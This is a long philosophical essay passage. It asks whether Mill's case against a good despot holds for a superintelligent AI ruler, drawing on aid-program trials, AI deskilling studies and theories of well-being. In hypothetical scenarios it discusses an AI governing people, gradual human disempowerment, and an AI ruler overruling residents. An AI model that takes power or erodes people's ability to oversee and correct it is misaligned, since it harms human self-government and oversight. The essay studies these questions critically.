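Foreign aid donors have spent tens of billions of dollars on similar programmes, in which villagers choose and run their own projects and are supposed to learn democratic habits by doing so. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, in *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), tested one such programme, called GoBifo, in 236 villages in Sierra Leone after its civil war. Half the villages, chosen at random, took part. Each received about $4,700, or roughly $100 per household, and about six months of a facilitator's help spread over three and a half years. GoBifo's rules encouraged women and young people to participate. For example, at least one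 of the three signatories to the village bank account had to be a woman.

The GoBifo programme ran well, and its villages got better latrines and schools and more trade. After it ended, the researchers gave all 236 villages in the study real decisions to make and observed what they did. In one exercise, each village got vouchers for building materials that it could use only if it raised money of its own. Just over half of the villages outside the programme raised the money, and the GoBifo villages did no better. In another exercise, villagers met to choose between a gift of salt and a gift of batteries. About 25 women came to a typical meeting and only two spoke, whether or not the village had been in the programme.

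Casey and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the old elites controlled the new committees. About half of the committee chairs were chiefs or elders, the same share as in villages that had set up committees without GoBifo. Mill feared something similar would happen in villages. The researchers contrast it with India, where reserved seats on village councils give women and members of lower castes "real power over sizable resources" and have changed what the councils spend money on.

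Four years might be too short for habits to change, so Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, returned to the same villages 11 years after the programme began. The buildings had lasted. GoBifo villages had an average of 3.5 out of 12 standard facilities, such as a well or a grain store, compared with 2.5 in the other villages. On an index of trust, cooperation and inclusion, GoBifo villages scored less than 0.07 standard deviations higher, a very small difference. Sierra Leonean policymakers had predicted about 0.25. When the district councils held a competition for $2,500 grants, GoBifo villages wrote no better proposals than the others.

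Casey and colleagues also summarise research on a similar programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Macartan Humphreys and others found no effects in the short run, and a follow-up eight years after the launch found no effect on local institutions or the inclusion of marginalised people.

The results in Sierra Leone may differ from Chengdu's because the chiefs never really gave up power, but the timing and method of the studies could also explain the difference. The Chengdu survey was done after six months, while the scheme was still running, and recorded what people said they did. The researchers in Sierra Leone observed what people did after the programme had ended. Chengdu's gains might look just as small under the same conditions.

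### Does the decision have to be real?

If Elster is right that politics improves people only when there is something to win, taking part in a body with no real power should teach little. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman published a relevant laboratory experiment in 2010. Students played a game in small groups in which each player did best by not cooperating while the others cooperated. They then voted on whether to fine players who did not cooperate. A computer decided at random whether to count the votes or to ignore them and pick a rule by chance. Players cooperated more under a fine their group had chosen than under the same fine imposed by the computer, even after the researchers allowed for how each person had voted.

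So having a vote that counts can change how people treat each other. But the effect appeared within one session among strangers, and cooperating in a game isn't the same as learning to judge a public question.

A binding vote may also not be enough by itself. Grillos (2021), in *Participation Improves Collective Decisions (When It Involves Deliberation)*, had 570 people in Nairobi work in groups to earn money for a shared fund. Some groups were assigned a task, some chose one by majority vote without discussion, and some talked until they agreed on one. Discussion led to better decisions, which people also thought were fairer, but there was only weak evidence that it changed how they behaved. The Chengdu scheme combined discussion with a vote, so Wu and colleagues can't tell which of them produced its effects.

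A French case suggests how people react when a government breaks a promise to listen to them. In 2019 and 2020, 150 citizens chosen by lot drew up climate proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He rejected some of them, and the government weakened others. In 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their work. But some of them had formed an association to campaign for the proposals, so the disappointment didn't make everybody passive. Unlike the members of a despot's advisory panel, they had been promised something and could vote against the president at the next election.

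Schools can offer a different kind of practice. Democracy Prep, a network of American charter schools, has its pupils lobby legislators and urge adults to vote. It admits pupils by lottery when it has too many applicants, so researchers at Mathematica, a policy research firm, could fairly compare applicants who were offered places with those who weren't. They estimated that attending raised pupils' turnout in the 2016 presidential election by about 12 percentage points. The pupils don't govern their school, so people can evidently gain something from practising for power they don't yet have. But these pupils knew they would soon be able to vote, while pupils taught the same lessons in a despot's schools would have no election to prepare for.

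### Which abilities need practice, and who does the work

An arena can have real power and still teach little if someone else does the difficult parts. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, discuss this risk for citizens' assemblies that use AI. Their organisation, DemocracyNext, promotes such assemblies. They list seven abilities that they think weaken without use:

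- examining your own views
- reasoning about evidence
- listening and giving reasons
- tolerating conflict and being open about your feelings
- reaching a shared judgement
- imagining alternatives
- guiding a group's discussion

The last four hardly appear in the surveys that researchers usually rely on, and they are close to what Mill meant by practical and moral capacities.

To distinguish tools that help people from tools that replace them, Chwalisz and colleagues use a test from the scientist David Krakauer, which asks whether people keep the ability when the tool is taken away. Someone trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without it. By this standard, they see little harm in software that translates or takes notes. A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, worked in seven languages, with AI summaries that facilitators checked before members read them. Chwalisz and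 colleagues worry much more about software that sorts a group's ideas into themes and returns them to the group. Facilitators told them that groups lose energy when this happens. They also object to AI that drafts people's contributions or replaces the person chairing the discussion.

They apply the same standard to human facilitators. A skilled facilitator who does everything can leave a group no more able to run a meeting than before, so the best ones gradually withdraw. The same reasoning applies to Rémusat's schoolmaster and to the despot. Even if the despot gave a council full power over its parks, he could keep its members from learning to govern by sending them a perfect briefing and a perfect chair.

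The division of tools into helpful and harmful is mostly reasoned guesswork. Chwalisz and colleagues say that few of the tools have been tested for these effects, and that researchers still need ways to measure the seven abilities. Their case for letting people struggle is plausible, but could easily be taken too far. Mill thought that ignorant people got a poor education when left to teach each other.

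### What small arenas seem unable to teach

A despot who wanted his subjects to learn from small-scale self-government would have to let their decisions stand, keep local bosses from taking the chair, and give informed advice without doing the work for them. Even then, people who had run a water board for twenty years might be good at comparing quotations and calming angry neighbours without ever having weighed the pensions of the old against the wages of the young. None of these experiments tested whether skill at running a water board carries over to choices like that. Schumpeter's example of a lawyer who reads a brief carefully but the political news carelessly is a reason to doubt that it does.

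Small-scale self-government also gives people little practice in opposing whoever is in charge. The Chengdu residents became more active in ways their government approved of or tolerated, but no more likely to petition it. People who run only what a ruler has handed them might become more active in their neighbourhoods without learning how to take power back from him.

Mill's sorting rule creates a further problem by giving learners the decisions that matter least, so they never have to bear responsibility for a serious mistake. Juries partly solve this, because jurors decide serious cases one at a time, with a judge to explain the law and a higher court that can overturn a conviction. A good despot could keep juries, but he would know whether the defendant was guilty. When a jury was about to convict an innocent person, he would have to either allow it or step in and show the jurors that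 their verdict had never really counted.

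## Which steps of Mill's argument hold for a superintelligent ruler

No human despot could know whether every defendant was guilty, but a superintelligence might come close. Some of Mill's nine premises therefore fit its subjects better than others. This section assumes, as Mill did, that the ruler is good.

Three premises hardly change. Mill granted premise 1, that the despot would run public affairs well, for the sake of argument, but it could actually be true of a superintelligence. Premise 6, that public business exercises people's capacities, is about the people, not the ruler. Premise 9, that improving people matters more than managing their affairs well, is a value judgement, though people who accept it have to give up more when the ruler manages better.

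Whether premise 2, that the people have no power over public decisions, holds depends on the kind of handoff. People might elect an AI, or keep all their legal powers and sign whatever it recommends, like Kokotajlo's child king. But Mill's other premises concern what people can expect their efforts to achieve, so a legal power that nobody has any reason to use wouldn't help them much.

### Suggestions the ruler doesn't need

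Premise 5, that people stop trying when they are certain that trying is useless, is stronger under a superintelligent ruler. The villager who saw that a new road would flood had some reason to speak up, because the king might not know. A superintelligence could hear every villager, but it would already know about the flooding, so the warning wouldn't change the route. Better administration can get villagers' suggestions heard, but it can't make them useful if they never improve on the ruler's plans.

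People could still tell the ruler what they want, for example that they would rather walk further than lose a row of lime trees. This is useful as long as the ruler can't predict what they will say. But it gives them little practice in judging other people's claims, just as patients learn little medicine by telling a doctor where it hurts.

The ruler's lifespan also matters. Subjects of a human despot can hope for something different from the next reign, but an AI need never die, so people could be certain that their grandchildren would have no influence either. Bentham's Bulldog favors making an early handoff reversible. That would leave people some hope, but only while they thought they might really reverse it.

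Premise 4, that people come to care about shared interests by doing things for them, also becomes stronger, because a superintelligence could take over far more of what people do than Mill's king, who couldn't plan everyone's week. *When Autonomy Breaks* compares rule by an AI that acts in humanity's best interests to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't manage their own affairs. It argues that once AI is much smarter than people, it will be "illogical" for them to decide for themselves and get worse results. That may be right about drains and pensions, where people mainly want the result, but it is wrong about cooking a friend's birthday dinner, because part of the point is to have cooked it. So people would probably go on caring for their friends, and the loss would mostly be in their concern for strangers, with whom they share things like drains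 and pensions.

### A ruler with nothing to fear from its subjects

Mill thought that rulers who answer to nobody need their subjects to be quiet. A superintelligence that controlled the police and the army wouldn't need this, and could let people publish, organise and protest as much as they liked. It could also leave whole areas of life alone for centuries.

Premise 8, that a despot can't give people enough freedom to prevent the damage and still remain a despot, looks false for a superintelligent ruler. Mill's reason was that an educated majority would eventually oppose the despot and win. A superintelligence would defeat that majority or persuade it. But part of Mill's dilemma remains, because people who organise and argue well but lose every time will learn that trying is useless, even though nobody has silenced them.

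Premise 7, that nothing else in most people's lives makes up for having no part in government, could become weaker or stronger. A superintelligence could give everyone the kind of private teaching Mill got from his father, and do it more patiently. But private life might also teach people less than it does now. The grain merchant gets good practice from judging harvests and persuading lenders, but an AI would do that job better too. The premise would hold if the ruler mostly did things for people and fail if it mostly taught them. Even teaching might not be enough, because the pupils would know their teacher already had a better answer to every public question.

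### Do people still think when a better answer is available?

This leaves premise 3, that most people think hard about a subject only when their thinking can have some practical effect. Nobody has tested it under a superintelligence, but researchers have studied what people do when an AI assistant can solve the problem they are working on.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 667 Americans online to solve fraction problems for $3.40, whether or not their answers were right. About half had an assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?" Of those with the assistant, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used it. So most people let the assistant do the thinking, but a fair number didn't, even though they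 had little incentive to think for themselves.

The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others. In a smaller first experiment, the figures were 57% and 74%, but that gap is probably too large, because the researchers' way of excluding people who couldn't do fractions worked less well in the group with AI. People in that group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%. In the larger experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. It was clearer among people who had asked the assistant for answers, who skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 7% in the group without AI. Since they chose to use the assistant that way, they may have been less willing to persist from the start, although they had done about as well as everyone else on a test beforehand.

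Bastani and colleagues ran a longer trial in a Turkish high school in 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four ninety-minute sessions of mathematics practice. Some used only textbooks and notes, while others had a program much like ChatGPT. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to the AI did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. A version designed to act as a tutor did less harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* also examines millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and finds that students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them.

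Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers, mostly junior, to write programs with a library of code they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Those engineers didn't finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz taken soon afterwards without AI, compared with 67% for the engineers who had worked alone. The gap was largest on debugging, or finding what is wrong with a program. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells AI coding assistants, reports that the seven engineers who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the assistant.

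All these people were learning something new. The evidence on existing skills is mixed, and most of it comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced the AI. The share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within a few months. Because the study only compared results before and after, some other change might explain the drop.

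Later research was more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after they used a similar system, and found no loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues found none over three years at a Japanese centre, where doctors who were already good at spotting growths improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, welcomes the result but notes that some of the researchers had developed the system. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the Japanese doctors found fewer cancers and large growths when the AI was on, and suggests that its marks may have drawn their attention to trivial growths.

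Doctors also don't always accept a better answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently kept thinking for themselves, but they may not have known how good the model was. People who had lived under a superintelligent government for thirty years would know how good its answers were.

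### How much fractions and colonoscopies resemble politics

The resemblance between these tasks and political decisions is fairly weak. A fraction problem has one right answer, and a doctor knows what an adenoma looks like. Somebody choosing between higher pensions and more nurses has to weigh the claims of strangers and persuade people who disagree, and may not see the results for twenty years. None of these studies measured whether people became less fair or less able to organise others. They bear mostly on the intellectual capacity in Mill's argument, and a little on the practical one, if giving up on a maths problem is similar to giving up on a political campaign.

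Debugging is probably the closest match to what most citizens do, which is to judge proposals that other people have written and notice when something is wrong. The engineers who used AI fell furthest behind in debugging. People may also not notice that they are losing this ability. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had received AI help with a game did not play reliably better without it than people who had never had help, yet they rated their own success more highly.

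The studies also fit Tocqueville's explanation of decline better than Mill's, because the participants kept the power to decide but missed the practice when something else did the work for them. People under a superintelligent ruler would lose both the power and the practice.

Premise 3 therefore seems true of most people when the question is dull and the answer is easy to look up. It is less clearly true of questions people care about. Computers have been better than every human at chess for decades, and millions of people still study it. But the rules forbid players from using computers, so a player's own moves decide the game. If politics is like chess in this respect, people would go on thinking about it as long as some decisions were really theirs.

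### Why willpower may not be enough

The engineers who asked only conceptual questions learned a good deal despite having an AI that could do everything. Perhaps people who want to keep their judgement could do the same under an AI ruler. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) argues that this would take "virtuous superheroes". Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" when they offer few invitations to use a capacity and discourage people from looking for others. Merely having the opportunity to use a capacity isn't enough. Anyone can ask a personal assistant to help them rely on it less, but an assistant that always offers to plan their day invites them to follow plans rather than make them.

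Trying harder is a poor remedy because willpower is a capacity that weakens in such surroundings. People also learn to value a skill by practising it with others who value it. A young woman who wanted to learn to run a town council would need colleagues, opponents and something to decide, and she can't get those through determination.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of competitive programmers, provides some support for the idea that surroundings matter. Among programmers who reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose practice had come to look more AI-assisted tended to do better. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and had excluded people who let it do their practising for them. The contest gives programmers a reason to use AI as a teacher, and citizens with nothing to decide have no comparable reason.

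Ferdman's argument is philosophical, and nobody has a way to measure how hostile an environment is to a capacity. It also doesn't show that every AI ruler would create a hostile environment. Ferdman thinks designers could build assistants that gradually make themselves unnecessary, and a good superintelligence could presumably do this better than the designers could.

### Losing influence without a ruler

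Even without a despot, people's capacities could be stunted in the way Mill describes. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need has pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the police, any government could neglect its people and still function. No AI would have to seize power for this to happen. Each firm and ministry would replace people because its rivals were doing so, and people would stop learning skills once they expected AI to take them over.

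A superintelligent ruler that doesn't need quiet subjects may not need capable ones either. Unlike the kings Mill put his hopes in, it would have no rivals pushing it to develop its subjects, so their development would depend entirely on its goodwill. If people instead gradually lost influence without any ruler taking over, there would be no goodwill to depend on, and they could lose their capacities without getting the despot's excellent management in return.

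This forecast's weak point is its assumption that people lose their political influence once they are no longer needed. American pensioners, for example, have kept theirs. *Gradual Disempowerment* would probably reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs, and nobody knows how pensioners would fare without them.

### A town's water over two generations

Suppose a town of 30,000 people in a dry region shares a reservoir with fruit growers. The council sets the price of water, decides when to replace pipes, and chooses who goes short in a drought. A superintelligence would make all these decisions better than the council. We can only guess how the town would change if it took over, but there is some evidence to base the guess on.

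Under full rule, the AI takes over and the water improves at once. People come to the first few public meetings. A grower asks for cheaper water for young trees, and the AI shows him, kindly and correctly, that it has already considered this and that it would come at the hospital's expense. After five years hardly anyone comes. The former councillors could still explain why the growers and the gardeners used to quarrel, but their grandchildren have never seen the quarrel, because the AI settles each conflict before anyone notices it. The grandchildren may be clever, sociable and good to their friends. But they have never had to give up water for a stranger, or ask a stranger to do so, and they don't know that people once had to make these decisions.

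If the AI only makes recommendations, the council keeps its vote. The first councillors know the subject and sometimes overrule the AI, and by assumption they are wrong each time. After a few dry summers, voters notice, and candidates promise to follow the advice. The next generation of councillors approves it in ten minutes. They have as much legal power as the first councillors but no practice in making the decision, so the town ends up about where it would have under full AI rule, perhaps twenty years later. It would go better if the AI only set out what each choice would do to growers, gardeners and the hospital, without saying which it preferred, because the councillors would then have to weigh the competing claims themselves.

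With reserved local choice, the AI keeps the water safe and the reservoir above a minimum level, and the town decides everything else. The town picks councillors by lot, so reluctant people take a turn. The AI answers factual questions but doesn't recommend anything. The council makes mistakes. One summer it sells too much water to the growers and has to close the swimming pool, and bills are always a little higher than they need to be. But by the second generation, many adults have served, and children have heard their parents argue about the pool over dinner. Of the three arrangements, this one should preserve people's capacities best, though it gives them no practice in making decisions about wars or pensions.

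This arrangement may also be the hardest to keep. The next town has full rule, lower bills and an open pool. Eventually somebody proposes handing over the pipes, because managing them is boring, and then the prices. Each proposal is sensible, as were the changes that led parents to stop taking part in the village school. Mill's despot faces an educated people demanding power he wants to keep, whereas this ruler faces people who want to give away power it would rather they kept. If it accepts, their capacities decline with their consent, and if it refuses, it overrules them to keep them able to govern themselves.

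## Is an unused capacity a loss if nobody needs it?

Suppose the town gives a ruler control of its water and then of everything else. After two generations, nobody there can weigh one stranger's claim against another's, but the ruler never makes a mistake and never stops caring about the people. Mill would be right that their capacities had been stunted, but the residents could still ask what they had lost by it.

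The answer depends on why the capacity was worth having. A fisherman who can swim might swim out to his boat. The ability could also save him if the boat sank, so it protects him even if he never falls in. And he might be better off for swimming well, whatever he does with it. Political judgement could likewise have value as a means to good decisions, as a safeguard against bad ones, or in itself.

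### What people needed judgement for

If political judgement is only a means, the residents have lost nothing, because they now get better decisions without it. Two common theories of well-being support this conclusion. Hedonists think that only pleasure is good in itself, and desire theorists think that a life goes well when people get what they want. The grandchildren enjoy their lives, and they don't miss an ability they never had.

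Some desire theorists count only the desires people would have under good conditions, such as when they know the facts. If the grandchildren understood what used to happen at council meetings, some might want to take part and others might be glad to have escaped them. This version of the theory would support Mill only if most of them wanted to take part, and nobody knows whether they would.

People have given up abilities for better tools before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian king Thamus, who objects to the invention of writing because people who trust it will stop practising their memory and will seem to know many things while knowing almost nothing. He was probably right about memory, since few people can now recite an epic poem, but hardly anyone would give up reading to get that ability back.

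Mental arithmetic is a more recent example. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives three reasons not to worry much that calculators have made people slower at it. Calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. The paper argues that language models are different because they make more mistakes and could weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together. An infallible despot would remove the worry about mistakes, but people would still lose much more than one narrow skill.

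### Is moral judgement like arithmetic?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks it would be a loss if people's moral skill declined, even if machines made better decisions. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls this decline "moral deskilling" and uses the example of soldiers whose weapons choose the targets. People become honest or brave by repeatedly acting that way, at first with guidance from someone who already does. A soldier who never has to decide whether to shoot gets no practice in deciding when not to. Vallor supposes, for the sake of argument, that robots would make fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers, but still thinks something would be lost by using them. She would find it sad if machines made every beautiful and useful object and nobody could make one by hand, and she thinks moral skill is far more valuable than handicraft.

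This won't persuade someone who doesn't mind unneeded skills, such as shoeing a horse, becoming rare. A better reason for treating moral judgement differently is that we sometimes care how a person reached a decision as well as whether it was right. A family whose application for a flat has failed may feel that somebody owed them some thought. The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research proposal led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, suggests that treating people with respect may partly consist in thinking carefully about decisions that seriously affect them. This is plausible for the family's application but less so for a schedule of pipe repairs, where most people just want a good schedule.

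Delegation might also give people time to develop other skills. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who lose technical skills could concentrate on judgement and virtue. That would be a good exchange for an engineer who no longer has to calculate loads. It works less well when people hand over the judgement itself.

There is little evidence on any of this. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the work on moral deskilling is mostly conceptual arguments and narrative reviews. So it is less safe to assume that moral capacities would fade than that people would forget how to set a water price.

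### Keeping the ability in case the ruler fails

In practice, people could never be sure that a ruler would stay good. If the ruler began to favour one region over another, they would need some political judgement to notice, and more to take over. Vallor makes a similar point about people who supervise machines. They need experience of making similar decisions for their judgement to be worth heeding when they overrule the machine, and they can't get that experience if the machine makes every decision.

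Suppose *p* is the chance that the ruler goes wrong, *q* is the chance that capable people would put things right when incapable people couldn't, *L* is the harm they would prevent, and *C* is the cost of keeping them capable. The ability is worth keeping as a safeguard if

$$p \times q \times L > C$$

If the ruler has a 1 in 100 chance of going wrong and capable people have a 1 in 10 chance of fixing it, keeping people capable is worth the cost only if the harm would be more than a thousand times as large. Permanent tyranny would easily be more than a thousand times as bad as slightly higher water bills.

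This brings back the protective justification, which Mill had set aside by assuming a good ruler. The safeguard is worthless if the ruler is certain to stay good, because *p* is then zero, but it may be worth a great deal if people are merely confident of that. Their confidence also becomes less reliable over time. The generation that hands over power may have tested the ruler carefully, but their grandchildren couldn't repeat the tests and would have to trust that it was good.

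The weak point is *q*. People who can judge a budget well would still have little chance against a hostile superintelligence that controlled the army. Their ability to govern is a more useful safeguard if the ruler breaks down, or makes a mistake that it is willing to let people correct.

People also have to think of checking. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave college students an on-screen calculator that sometimes showed wrong answers. One question asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. Of the 94 students who used it on that question, only 20 corrected the answer or checked it again. On a harder division problem, 8 of 109 did. Students who were better with numbers were more likely to notice the errors, which supports the safeguard argument. But most college students can work out the grandmother's age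 without a calculator, so the ability alone evidently isn't enough. In a later experiment, an incentive to do well made students more accurate overall but no more suspicious of the calculator.

The better an automated system works, the less practice people get, and the harder the problems they face when it fails, because it could handle the easy ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The Australian proposal describes the same difficulty and suggests asking people to decide a random sample of cases. A superintelligent ruler could let the council manage one drought in ten, though the council would learn little if it knew the ruler would correct its mistakes.

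A safeguard doesn't require everyone to be capable. Just as a town relies on a small fire brigade, a country could rely on a few thousand people trained to inspect the ruler's work. Most people would then be as ignorant of public affairs as Mill feared. If the aim is protection, the best reason to spread the ability more widely is that the inspectors might hide what they found or use it for themselves.

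A good AI could also make people less cooperative for reasons other than lack of practice. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who deal with each other through AI agents. Some are selfish, and the others will cooperate if they expect the other side to do the same. In the model, a "moral" AI can only cooperate, so choosing one makes a person's promise believable. This allows some cooperation even when there are too few cooperative people to sustain it otherwise. But selfish people can cheat anyone whose AI can't cheat back, so they do better and become more common. Eventually nobody chooses the moral AI, and fewer cooperative people are left than before it arrived.

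Ao and Wu have no data on real people, and they also show that selfish people may lose their advantage if others can refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't use a moral AI. A ruler that prevented cheating would remove that advantage too. But if the ruler then failed, its subjects would be poorly prepared to deal with each other as well as to govern.

### Whether the ability is good in itself

Perfectionists think that some things make a life better even if nobody wants or enjoys them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes two versions. In one, a good life develops the capacities that belong to human nature, as Humboldt believed. The other is simply a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. By either standard, the grandchildren could be perfectly happy and still have worse lives in one respect.

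The philosopher Thomas Hurka explains why using an ability might be good in itself. In *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and John Tasioulas, he discusses Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that can give people the pleasure of any activity. People in the machine think they are curing cancer or climbing Everest, but they aren't. Hurka concludes that knowledge and achievement, as well as pleasure, are good, and that harder achievements are better.

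He illustrates this with a scoring system in which each goal you achieve gets one point, plus one for every other goal you achieved as a means to it. Suppose a resident gets the town's old pipes replaced. To do this she has to raise the money and win over the fruit growers, and each of these requires achieving two smaller goals. The four smaller goals score one point each, the two larger ones score three each, and replacing the pipes scores seven, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would total only seven. If the ruler replaces the pipes instead, the water is just as good, but she scores nothing.

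In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argues that people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities become more developed or complex. Even a hedonist could accept this claim, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle. For example, someone who plays both chess and draughts well usually prefers chess. If Rawls is right, the grandchildren may be missing a pleasure they know nothing about. But this is only a tendency, and they could get the same kind of pleasure from chess. Rawls also accepted that if a man really enjoyed nothing except counting blades of grass, counting them would be good for him.

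The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach distinguishes between what people do and what they are able to do. Someone who is fasting may be as badly nourished as someone who is starving, but has chosen not to eat, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains. A resident who could judge the price of water but leaves it to the ruler is like the person who is fasting. Her grandchildren are like the person who is starving, because they can't judge the price and so have no choice, though they don't feel the lack.

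Fasting is an imperfect comparison, because someone who is fasting can eat tomorrow, while someone who has left every public question to the ruler for thirty years may no longer be able to judge one. To keep the option, people would have to use the ability sometimes, and they would need opportunities to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* ties capabilities to real opportunities, so schools could teach a despot's subjects to judge budgets without giving them the capability to govern.

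### Why these abilities, and who should pay

Perfectionists have to explain why political judgement matters more than skill at shoeing horses. The usual answer is that reasoning is central to human nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on perfectionism, the philosopher Dale Dorsey doubts that any account of human nature can both explain what is good for people and give plausible results. For example, humans are also naturally good at deceiving each other, but few people would want a ruler to preserve that skill.

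Even if reasoning is central to human nature, a physicist does plenty of it without thinking about political questions such as pensions. The article points out that people with different talents may do best by developing different sides of their nature. So perfectionism gives everyone a good reason to do something difficult, but a weaker reason to take part in politics. The argument is stronger for fairness to strangers, because it is harder to imagine a fully developed person who lacks it.

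Perfectionists also disagree about whose development counts. One version, associated with the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, counts only the greatest achievements, so a despot who supported a few geniuses and neglected everyone else would do well by that standard. Hurka (2021) says in *Perfectionism* that a perfectionist theory's politics depend largely on what it counts as good, and that including self-direction favours liberty. Perfectionists who don't count self-direction as a good could therefore welcome the despot, and including it assumes much of what Mill was trying to prove.

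Keeping people capable also costs money, and not everyone who pays will care about the result. If the town keeps its council, a resident who would rather spend her evenings gardening pays higher bills to support other people's idea of a good life. Many liberal philosophers think the state should stay neutral between such ideas. Will Kymlicka argues that a person's life doesn't go better when it is led by values the person doesn't endorse. If he is right, a year on the council won't improve the gardener's life unless she sees the point of it.

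That seems too strong, because people often learn to value an activity by doing it. The encyclopedia article gives the example of people with no opinion about art who visit museums because of a tax break, and suggests they may still benefit. Perfectionists can also reply that every government influences how people live. A ruler who makes every decision encourages people to leave decisions to others, so whichever town the gardener chooses will shape her.

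But a ruler who forced people to govern themselves for their own good would be treating them much as Kant's paternal government treats its subjects. The safeguard argument is easier to defend to the gardener, because it justifies the burden on her by protection that she probably wants.

### Politics as a game

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for if AI could do everything better. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom thinks people could adjust fairly easily to a world without jobs, given a leisure culture that taught them to enjoy conversation, nature, the arts and games. He calls the problem of living without jobs "shallow redundancy". The harder problem, "deep redundancy", arises when even self-improvement needs no effort, because tiny machines exercise people's bodies while they sleep and AI edits new skills into their brains.

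Brain editing would make the loss of capacities much less serious, since the grandchildren could get their political judgement back without study. But they would depend on the ruler's technology, and if they needed that judgement because the ruler had failed, they might have no safe way to get it.

Bostrom is optimistic about life under deep redundancy. He expects intense pleasure and beauty, and "artificial purpose" from challenges that AI would design for people. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz argues that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people might no longer be able to do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Mill would probably doubt that people could go on caring about strangers without doing anything for them. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh the pleasures against the lost meaning.

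The philosopher Bernard Suits, whom Hurka discusses, thought that people in a perfect world would spend their time playing games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, use clubs to get the ball to the hole when they could carry it there. One of Suits's characters can order a house by telepathy but builds it by carpentry because that takes more skill. The residents could treat politics the same way, by setting up a council that may not ask the ruler for advice. Some would probably work hard at it, as people still do at chess.

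Hurka thinks such a game would have real value because it is difficult and the players choose it for its difficulty. But he considers it a lesser good than work that helps people, so he thinks we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. Similarly, someone who went through all the steps of a medical treatment when a button could cure the patient wouldn't achieve the further good of curing anyone.

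A political game would also give people little practice in being fair. Vallor doubts that simulations can be serious enough to teach virtue. If the council only pretends to cut the growers' water, its members never have to face a grower who has lost his trees. If it really cuts the water, the grower suffers for the sake of other people's practice, whereas a golfer who refuses to carry the ball to the hole hurts nobody else.

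The fairest arrangement would be a village whose adults had all agreed to manage without the ruler and accept the consequences, though their children would have to accept them too. Such a village could preserve all three of Mill's capacities in the people who moved there. But Mill wanted everyone to have practice in using these capacities, including people like the gardener, who would never choose to move there.
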